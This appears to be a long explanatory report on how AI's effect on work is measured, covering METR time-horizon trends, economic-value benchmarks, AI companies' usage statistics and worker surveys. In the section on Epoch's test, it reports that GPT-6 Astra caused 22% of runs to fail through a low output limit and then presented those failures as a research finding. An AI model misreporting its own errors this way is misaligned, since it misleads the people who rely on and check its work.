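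In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In March 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of around seven months, or slightly more than a threefold increase in a year. The best horizon at that time was about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

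The update also covers work that is harder to score, where models are improving but remain weaker. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are probably weaker at such work because developers have improved them largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

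The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. The human times for long tasks are especially uncertain. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the test before the November update, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

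Making a task take people ten times as long may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizon can therefore keep doubling at a steady pace while AI's rate of improvement changes.

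The trend may also be a poor guide to work outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam infers the extrapolated horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. The companies' internal horizons would also be shorter if some of their tasks were impossible.

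Even so, a large gap is plausible given how METR designs its tasks. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people whose completion times set the task lengths are new to the material. An employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" in 30 minutes. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when it grades the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The RLI results are another reason not to apply time horizons to all work, because the method assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI.

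### From a good score to useful work

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the RLI and a similar test called APEX-Agents. They expect scores to rise along with real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job. The tests leave out deciding whether the work is worth doing, writing the request and gathering the files, which take much of the effort in many jobs.

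Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

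People have to check AI work for mistakes like this one, and checking takes time. Suppose a task would take a person *H* hours. She gives it to an AI first, spends *R* hours checking the result, and redoes the work from scratch if it isn't acceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, she spends an average of *R* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours, so she saves time only if *R* is less than *pH*.

The median RLI project takes 11.5 hours, so an AI that succeeds 2.5% of the time would save her time only if she could check its work in under 17 minutes. At a 15.8% success rate, she would have about an hour and 50 minutes. A modest rise in the success rate can therefore make AI worth trying even while it still fails most of the time. The calculation counts failed drafts as worthless, which is too pessimistic when they are easy to repair. It also leaves out failures she doesn't notice, which makes it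 too optimistic if the mistakes look as convincing as the fake bathroom picture.

The cost of the AI matters too, because a score that ignores it can rise when somebody pays for more attempts, as well as when a model becomes more capable. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every RLI project, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, while the professionals' work was worth about $600 on average. The actual cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching the limit. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that effort on GDPval tasks varies widely between models, with GPT-6 Astra averaging 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 averaging 60.

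Success rates also give every failure the same weight. A badly laid-out slide is a nuisance, but an error in a contract can lead to a lawsuit, and whoever signs the contract remains responsible for it. An AI that usually writes better contracts than a lawyer might still need a lawyer's review if its rare errors are worse.

Finally, nobody buys what the AI produces in a test. Clients paid for the original freelance projects, so there was demand for that work at a human price. If AI made animated advertisements almost free, companies might order many more of them, but the extra ones could be worth very little. In the accounting formula, these tests help to estimate the possible gain among adopters, but not the adoption rate. Even their evidence about the gain is indirect, because the AI usually works alone, whereas most workers use it as an assistant. METR's experiments with software developers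 come closer to measuring the gain from using AI as an assistant.

### Measuring ability before anyone uses it

The main advantage of these tests is that researchers can run them without waiting for adoption, as soon as a model comes out or earlier if the developer gives them access. If a model could handle a receptionist's calls, a suitable test would show this even if no clinic had bought it, whereas surveys and usage records would show nothing until people started using the model. Repeating the same tasks with each new model also helps with forecasting, because it separates improvements in AI from the spread of existing systems.

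The lead time depends on how much of the real job the test includes. When a model passes a narrow coding test, employers may still have to reorganise their work before they benefit. Epoch's test is closer to actual use. Its results showed that Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also removed the task from the test, so the 65% score excludes the part of its work where AI has made the most progress.

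## What do AI companies' usage records show?

Tests measure what a model can do on tasks that researchers set. To learn what people ask AI to do, researchers use AI companies' usage records. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published statistics from these records since early 2025. The companies use AI models to sort the conversations, because there are millions of them, too many for a team to read, and most users wouldn't want anyone reading theirs.

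### From a conversation to a statistic

Anthropic's Economic Index turns conversations into statistics in five steps. The other companies use variations on the same method.

1. Anthropic draws a sample. For *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and from its API, through which other software sends requests to Claude. They all dated from 5 to 12 February.
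2. Claude reads the transcripts. Analysts receive labels and totals, which describe groups of conversations without revealing what any one person wrote.
3. Claude assigns each conversation to a single O\*NET task. The full list has more than 18,000 tasks, so Claude works through groups of tasks arranged in three levels, as *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains.
4. Claude labels how the person worked with it. Two of the five labels, directive and feedback loop, count as automation. The other three count as augmentation: task iteration (refining something together), validation (checking the user's own work) and learning (explaining something).
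5. Anthropic adds up the labels and leaves out very small groups. In the first edition, a task counted as having Claude use only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts concerned it.

Suppose a purchasing manager pastes in a supplier's letter and asks for an English translation. Claude would probably classify the conversation under a translator's task and label it directive. The statistics would then include one more automated conversation for translators, even though no translator was involved and, without Claude, the manager might have guessed what the letter meant.

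Since the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) has also had Claude answer questions about each transcript, including whether the conversation was for work, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded.

### What changed between editions

| Data from | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 43% automation | Not covered |
| August 2025 | About 50% automation, slightly ahead of augmentation | 77% automation |
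| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | 75% automation |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation down sharply |

The first edition covered only the free and Pro versions of Claude, according to The Decoder. By the September 2025 edition, directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of chat use, and automation had overtaken augmentation. Anthropic suggested this was because Claude more often got things right the first time and users had become more confident in it, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports. That edition was the first to cover API use, where Anthropic classed 77% of business use as automation. The November figures in the table appear in TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*.

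Automation in chat later fell while Claude kept improving, which is hard to explain if better models and growing confidence caused the earlier rise. A simpler explanation is that some of the most automated work moved out of chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API. Suppose 40 of every 100 chat conversations concern coding, and 60% of those count as automated, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall automation share is 48%. If half the coding moves to another product, 36 of the remaining 80 conversations count as automated, so the share drops to 45% although nobody works any differently.

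The fall in API automation is even harder to interpret. By February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a large share of the API traffic in the sample. It splits work into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. One call might contain little more than a file or test output, with no instruction from a person. A programmer who hands a whole feature to the agent could therefore generate dozens of records, few of which look like delegation. Anthropic also reports that augmentation in the API rose only slightly, which suggests that many of the new records fit neither category. The drop is poor evidence that businesses took work back from AI, and part of it may reflect businesses delegating more work to AI.

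The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chat use in November to 19% in February. AI spreading to more kinds of work may explain some of this drop, but so may other changes over the same period. Coding moved to the API, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Almost all the work tasks in the February sample had already appeared in earlier samples.

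For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily ones and added labels for what each conversation produced. Claude's classifier found an output in 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These labels make the records easier to relate to paid work, since a report is closer to something an employer would pay for than "a conversation about marketing". However, the labels don't show whether anyone used the output.

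The same edition compared how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only conversations with its mid-range Sonnet models. The product seems to affect how people work with AI, although people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code.

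Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. Those who used Claude in more automated ways expected AI to take on more of their tasks but were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. Enthusiasts are probably quicker to hand over whole tasks, so this pattern may reflect who chooses to delegate more than how delegating affects people. Only 12% of the respondents were women.

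In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June 2026 as its latest update. The company has since published narrower studies, including one of scientists.

### How Microsoft, OpenAI and Google do it

Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI: Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*, separated the user's goal from the AI's action. In their example, someone asks how to print a document. The user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40% of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, the goal and the action had no work activity in common. A method that gives each conversation a single task would have to count the printing question either as help for an office worker or as AI doing a trainer's job.

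Tomlinson and colleagues also avoided guessing the user's occupation. They had GPT-4o compare each conversation with O\*NET's intermediate activities, which different occupations share, and select all that applied. Dozens of occupations have their own programming tasks, which a classifier couldn't reliably tell apart, but programming is a single activity at this level.

They then combined the results into a score for each occupation. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of activity in the Copilot sample. It adds its weight in the occupation, multiplied by the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task and by the share in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Interpreters and translators scored highest. Copilot users regularly did 98% of the activities in that occupation, and the AI completed the task in 88% of conversations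 and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 57%. Multiplying these three figures gives a score of 0.49, which doesn't mean that AI does half of a translator's work.

Absolute claims depend heavily on the choice of the 0.05% threshold. Almost no US workers have half their work covered if an activity needs 1% of Copilot use to count, but almost all do if 0.01% is enough. Tomlinson and colleagues use the score only to compare occupations, because the ranking changes little with the threshold. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) repeated this kind of count with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It found that 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared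 with about 4% in Anthropic's first study.

OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT used about 1 million conversations. GPT-5 mini matched each one to an intermediate work activity, and OpenAI reported the results at a broader level and in 24 categories of its own. A newer OpenAI study, *Work at the Frontier*, links messages to the roles that ChatGPT Business users gave when they signed up. It found that 16.8% of work messages concerned a task associated with another occupation, and 21.8% a task associated with the sender's own. The remaining messages weren't specific to any occupation. Of the occupation-specific messages, 43.5% therefore came from people in a different line of work, as OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports. The purchasing manager with the letter is not an unusual case, and inferring a user's job from the task will often give the wrong answer.

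Google's ATLAS study is the largest, covering 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026 with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, a chat feature in Google's search engine. PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs* reports that the use spanned 68% of jobs but only 21% of their tasks. Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) reports that less than 10% of interactions seemed to be aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work. TechInformed warns against comparing this with Anthropic's much higher automation figures, because the two companies define automation differently and study different kinds of use. Google also classifies non-work use, using categories from the official American survey of how people spend their time.

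### Each product has its own users

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of API use, but 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. A larger sample of Claude conversations would describe Claude's users more precisely, but it would not represent the workforce any better.

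The skew causes problems when economists turn usage records into exposure scores and then check whether the most exposed occupations have lost jobs. Yin and Ogut ran this kind of analysis ten times on the same 13.1 million observations from US census data for 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the exposure scores. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. A standard increase in exposure reduced the chance of being employed by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude chat data and by 0.22 points with the latest. Because the employment data were identical, the larger estimate is not evidence that AI's effect grew.

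They then adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of US jobs. The estimated effect shrank by 42% with data from Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. It shrank by 93% with a score that combines Claude use and the Eloundou ratings, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The most exposed occupations also changed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

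Yin and Ogut also found that scores based on Claude's chat data and scores based on its API data gave employment effects with opposite signs. They attribute this to the different users, since the same classifier labeled both sets of records, but that conclusion is too strong. The API estimates weren't statistically significant, and a request from an agent is a different kind of record from a conversation, even if the same model labels both. The adjustment corrects for how often each occupation appears, but not for which parts of their jobs people use AI for. It also assumes that a conversation about bookkeeping comes from a bookkeeper.

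Even so, the analysis is a good reason to distrust any employment estimate based on one company's records. Yin and Ogut recommend repeating such estimates with another platform's data and with workforce weights. Usage records also differ from surveys of workers, partly because of how classifiers match conversations to tasks.

### A model decides whether the work succeeded

Anthropic uses Claude to judge from the transcript whether a conversation succeeded. The transcript shows whether the user complained, but not whether a client accepted the resulting report or the code failed a week later.

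*Learning curves* reports that Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow tasks and allowed for differences in model, country and type of use. People may get better at using Claude with practice. But those who had poor results may have left, so that only satisfied people remain among the long-standing users. Experienced users may also write in ways that lead Claude to rate their conversations as more successful.

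Microsoft checked a model's judgments of whether Copilot had completed tasks against users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Across types of work, completion rates correlated strongly with the share of positive feedback (0.83 for user goals and 0.76 for AI actions). For individual conversations, the correlation was only 0.28. The model's judgments may therefore be good enough to show that Copilot handles writing better than data analysis, but they are a weak guide to whether it completed a particular piece of work. The feedback is also imperfect because users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

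Coding leaves better evidence of success than most other work. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic looked for signs such as passing tests or code that the user had saved to the project, which have no equivalent in the transcripts of most other work. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient, even with access to the finished files.

### What the companies leave out

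Anthropic and Google sell the products whose use they measure, and outsiders can't rerun the classification on the original conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that a handful of companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often address the companies' own questions. Public datasets lean towards casual use.

To widen access, Anthropic ran a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the designs, and the company collected the data for the groups, which analyzed the results independently. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and Google likewise excluded paid API use, Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise from ATLAS.

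These omissions probably include the uses that matter most for jobs. A company that wants AI to answer its phones or process its invoices will usually connect a model to its own software through an API rather than have staff type into a chat window. Anthropic's main index includes API use, which is an advantage over the other studies. But it covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, and researchers can rarely tell from a request how many people used to do the work.

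### What the records are good for

Usage records have some advantages over surveys. Most surveys reach too few people in each occupation to show much about individual tasks, and they depend on respondents' memories. AI companies can count what people did across thousands of tasks, and can do so within days.

Some patterns suggest that the labels reflect real differences in use, because a classifier that assigned topics at random would not produce them. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later.

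The greatest advantage of usage records for forecasting is speed. In February 2026, Anthropic could see that automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months. Employment statistics couldn't have shown such a change for months, if at all. A doubling in share may still be small in absolute terms, and one large customer could account for much of it. But the increase in sales outreach is an early and specific reason to look more closely at sales jobs.

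The records are most reliable for measuring short-term changes within one product, as long as the company keeps the classifier the same and reports any change in who uses the product. They are also good evidence of what current users do with AI, and Yin and Ogut recommend them for that purpose despite their criticisms. They are much weaker evidence about people who don't use the product, including workers whose tasks an employer has already automated.

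### Scientists' sessions and scientists' time

A task's share of AI usage is more informative when compared with the share of working time it takes up. If 30% of conversations are about writing, for example, whether that is high depends on how much of the job is writing. In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic compared 207,000 research sessions from August and September with estimates of how researchers divide their time.

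| Research activity | Share of research time | Share of sessions in chat and Cowork | Share of sessions in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing's share of chat and Cowork sessions is twice its share of research time, while data gathering's share of sessions is less than half its share of research time. Yet when Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, they ranked generating ideas as the most important activity for their results and data gathering second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) summarises Anthropic's explanations: data gathering often involves physical work, scientists may discuss ideas in sessions that the classifier labels as something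 else, and some would rather come up with ideas themselves. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers, 8% of sessions concerned ideas, so this share also depends on which product is sampled.

None of these percentages measures the share of the work that AI does. Suppose a typical writing session replaces 15 minutes of a scientist's work and a typical data analysis session replaces an hour. In 100 chat sessions with the mix above, writing would replace 8 hours of work and data analysis almost 34, although the numbers of sessions are nearly equal. Estimating the time each conversation saves has its own difficulties.

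Both the time shares and the usage data in this comparison also rely on model-generated estimates. The time shares come from *SciNet*, a list of research tasks generated with language models. They leave out teaching, reviewing and other non-research work, which take up 63.4% of researchers' time by SciNet's estimate. For the usage data, Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the classifier chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64% after excluding the half of the transcripts that still contained wording from the correct label. Anthropic's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when it kept only the sessions that the classifier was most confident about. The broad categories in the table are therefore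 more reliable than any figure for a single task, but real transcripts may be messier than artificial ones.

In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study from the same week, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, whereas data analysis was the largest category in Anthropic's study. The two studies use different categories, and OpenAI's average gives every scientist equal weight, while heavy users count for more in Anthropic's totals. Claude's popularity among programmers probably also contributes to the difference. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. A scientist who writes code with Claude and papers with ChatGPT would appear in both studies, but each company's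 records would cover only part of her AI use.

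## What do workers report, and why do usage records disagree?

A survey can cover all of a person's AI use, across every company's products, and it can include people who use no AI. The survey with the most detail on tasks is the Real-Time Population Survey, which provided the US adoption rates that Bick and colleagues compared with exposure scores. It has run since 2020 and covers Americans aged 18 to 64. Each quarterly wave reaches about 5,000 people, of whom roughly 3,500 have jobs.

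### From a job title to ten tasks

Nobody could answer questions about all 2,040 of O\*NET's detailed activities, so Bick and colleagues use each worker's occupation to shorten the list:

1. The worker types in a job title and picks the closest match from a list of suggestions.
2. She sees the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important in that occupation.
3. She ticks the ones she does. The average worker ticks 4.7.
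4. If she has said that she uses generative AI for her job, she also ticks the tasks it regularly helps her with.

A task's adoption rate is the number of people who tick it in the last step divided by the number who tick it in the third step. Bick and colleagues added these task questions in August 2025. Their results combine four survey waves up to May 2026 and cover nearly 14,000 workers.

### Many users, few hours

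*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that in May 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33.3% in August 2024. Adoption rates exceed 20% in more than 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks, but they exceed 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest rates are for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%).

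Many workers in an occupation can use AI even if few use it for any single task. Suppose a job has five tasks and 30% of workers use AI for each one. The share who use AI for at least one task is 30% if the same people use it for all five, and 83% if each worker's choices are independent from task to task. Real occupations fall between these two cases.

Workers also spend little of their time using AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports the survey's estimate that workers used it for 6.3% of all work hours in May. Since 45.2% of workers used AI, each user spent an average of about 14% of their hours on it, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The average time per user has been flat since November 2024, so total hours have grown because of new users.

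The average can stay flat even if established users spend more time with AI, because newcomers may use it less. If 31 established users went from five hours a week to six, and 14 newcomers used AI for just under three, the average would still be five. The survey could also miss an increase because, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain, respondents choose between ranges such as "1 to 4 hours" a day. Somebody who went from an hour and a half to three and a half would give the same answer. The survey also counts only time spent actively using AI, so it excludes the hours an agent works while its user does something else.

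In its newest wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts AI adoption at work at 40.5%, nearly five percentage points lower than in May, and AI's share of work hours at 5.3%. With about 3,500 workers per wave, simple random sampling would give a margin of error of about ±2.3 points for a change between two waves. Weighting makes the true margin wider, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Summer holidays may have caused it, although there was no such dip in August 2025. The mix of respondents may also have changed, or some workers may really have stopped using AI.

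Any extrapolation from this series therefore depends on the end point. Adoption rose by ten points in the year to May 2026 but by only three in the year to August. In other polling, use grew rapidly over the same summer. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. That figure includes personal use, so it could rise even if fewer people used AI at work.

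### Why people with the same tasks differ

The task a worker is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether she uses AI for it, but the figure rises to 44% after accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI. If two accountants both prepare reports and analyse data, most likely one uses AI for both tasks and the other for neither.

Much of this jump comes from the difference between users and non-users. Workers who say they don't use AI for their job aren't asked the last question, so all their tasks count as done without it. Suppose 45% of workers use AI, each for a random half of their tasks. Knowing who is a user would then explain 35% of the variation, even though every user relies on AI for the same share of tasks. The survey's 44% is therefore compatible with fairly modest differences among users. Some of the rest may reflect how people fill in surveys, since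 a respondent who ticks boxes freely will look like a heavy user.

Adding age, sex, race and education raises the 11% only to about 13%, but groups can still differ in how much they use AI. In a Census Bureau survey from March 2026, 30% of the men who had used AI at work used it every day, compared with 17% of the women. If the users were half men and half women, sex would still explain only about 2% of the variation in daily use, because most users of either sex did not use it daily.

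Bick and colleagues suggest that experience accounts for part of the difference between people, because someone who has learned to use AI for one task needs less time to try it on the next. Current users who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks they do. But people who liked AI from the beginning would start earlier and use it more widely even if experience made no difference.

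To separate learning from enthusiasm, Bick and colleagues looked at how often other people use AI for the rest of each worker's tasks. If people often use AI for those tasks, the worker is more likely to have started using it for reasons unrelated to her own interest in technology. By this method, a 10-point increase in AI use on a worker's other tasks raises her use on a given task by 5 to 7 points. A similar comparison suggests that using AI at work makes people more likely to use it at home.

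The method's weakness is that people with different tasks often have different jobs, and keen users of technology may choose jobs with tasks that suit AI. Comparing workers within the same detailed occupation reduces this problem, but their tasks are too similar for the method to work well. In that comparison, the estimate falls to 1.3 points, with a margin of error of nearly ±7. Learning is a plausible explanation, but the survey can't rule out others, such as an employer who provides AI tools and encourages staff to use them for everything.

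The explanation matters for forecasts. If experience drives adoption, use will spread to more tasks even if models stop improving. If employers' decisions drive it, use could jump in one company and stay flat in another where people do the same work.

### Why a task's share of chats is not its adoption rate

Usage records don't contain adoption rates, so they can't be compared directly with the survey. They show how conversations divide between tasks, which depends on ω and *a* from the accounting formula (a task's share of all work and its adoption rate) and on *n*, the number of chats a user needs each time she does the task with AI. The number of chats about task *t* is then proportional to

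ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Dividing by the total for all tasks gives the task's share of chats, *c*. For any two tasks *t* and *s*, the total cancels out:

cₜ / cₛ = (ωₜ / ωₛ) × (aₜ / aₛ) × (nₜ / nₛ)

The ratio of two tasks' chat shares equals the ratio of their adoption rates only if the other two ratios, for how common the tasks are and how many chats each needs, multiply to 1. Suppose two tasks are equally common and have the same adoption rate, but one needs ten chats and the other needs one. The first gets 10 of every 11 chats, or 91%, and the second gets 9%. Anyone who read these shares as a measure of adoption would wrongly conclude that adoption is ten times as high for the first task.

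A task can have a higher AI adoption rate than another but generate fewer chats because it is less common. If each use of AI takes the same number of chats, a task that makes up 2% of work and has a 60% adoption rate will generate fewer chats than one that makes up 10% of work and has a 20% adoption rate.

Changes in share over time can mislead in the same way. If a better model cut the ten chats in the first example to two, that task's share would fall from 91% to 67% with no change in adoption. A falling share can therefore mean that AI has become better at a task. To turn shares into adoption rates, researchers need outside data on how common each task is, how many chats it takes, and the overall level of AI use.

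### The survey against three companies' records

Converting survey answers into shares comparable with the chat data is easier than the reverse. Bick and colleagues count every case in which a worker uses AI for a task, then calculate each task's share of those cases. This method treats every task as needing the same number of chats. They compare the resulting shares with published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities.

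A correlation of 1 in the table below would mean that two sources' shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The rank correlation uses only the order of the tasks.

| Sources compared | 332 tasks | 332 tasks, rank only | 37 broader groups | 9 broadest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
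| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The companies' records differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the survey, so differences between what people report and what they do can't fully explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from confusion between similar tasks, which matters less once those tasks are grouped. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records match closely on the nine broadest groups, but Microsoft's still differ from all the other sources.

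The rank correlations are much higher than the ordinary ones because a few very large categories cause most of the disagreement. The ten largest tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' records, but 22% in the survey. The next table shows the largest task in each source, with shortened task names.

| Task | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation lists it |
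|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

### Who edits documents?

Editing alone accounts for half of the total disagreement between the survey and OpenAI's records, measured by squared differences. Adoption can't explain the gap, because 45% of the workers who say editing is one of their tasks use AI for it, and if all of them did, editing's share in the survey would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

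The likelier cause is that O\*NET treats editing as a separate task in only a few occupations. Lawyers edit contracts and scientists edit papers, but O\*NET includes this work in larger tasks such as preparing legal documents or conducting research. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause, she would report in the survey that she uses AI to prepare legal documents. A classifier given only her request will probably label it "edit written materials". Requests from people in many other jobs get the same label, which makes the category large.

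By contrast, almost none of the companies' records concern "direct organizational operations", the largest task in the survey. A manager may report using AI for this task when she brainstorms, checks figures and drafts a memo with it. But in her chats she asks for help with each of those activities separately, so the chats are classified under them rather than under the broader task.

Chat records are better at showing what people do with AI, and the survey is better at showing which part of a job it serves. The survey's 0.1% for editing greatly understates how much people edit with AI, because the survey never offers editing as an option to most of those who do it. Earlier waves asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it does in OpenAI's data.

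The problem is worse when researchers use chat records to rank occupations. If they credit all editing chats to the occupations that list editing as a task, a small group of workers appears to use AI on an enormous scale, while lawyers and scientists appear to use it less than they do. Several studies of AI and employment rely on rankings built this way. Bick and colleagues recommend using their adoption rates instead, or sorting chats by basic activity without inferring the user's occupation.

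The disagreement has other sources besides classification. OpenAI's data count individual messages, Anthropic's count whole conversations, and Microsoft's divide a conversation between all the tasks it matches. A long exchange about one document therefore counts for more in OpenAI's data than in Anthropic's. The Anthropic data also date from early 2025, before the first of the four survey waves. Each product attracts different people, and Yin and Ogut distinguish between having too many users from some occupations and having unusual users within an occupation. Claude's popularity with programmers probably explains part of Anthropic's large share for designing computer systems. Bick and colleagues couldn't measure how much each of these differences contributes.

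### How far to trust the survey

The survey's respondents belong to an online panel of about 15 million people run by Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, and receive a small payment. The panel isn't a random sample of the population, so Bick and colleagues set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weight the answers to match official statistics. The results are close to government figures for some things the researchers didn't adjust for, such as working from home. The survey's estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with one from a survey that sampled home addresses at random.

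These checks are reassuring but can't rule out every bias. People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and education. Computing and mathematics degrees are more common among graduates in the survey than in official data. Bick and colleagues also remove people who answer too fast and responses that seem to come from bots, which presumably become harder to detect as AI improves.

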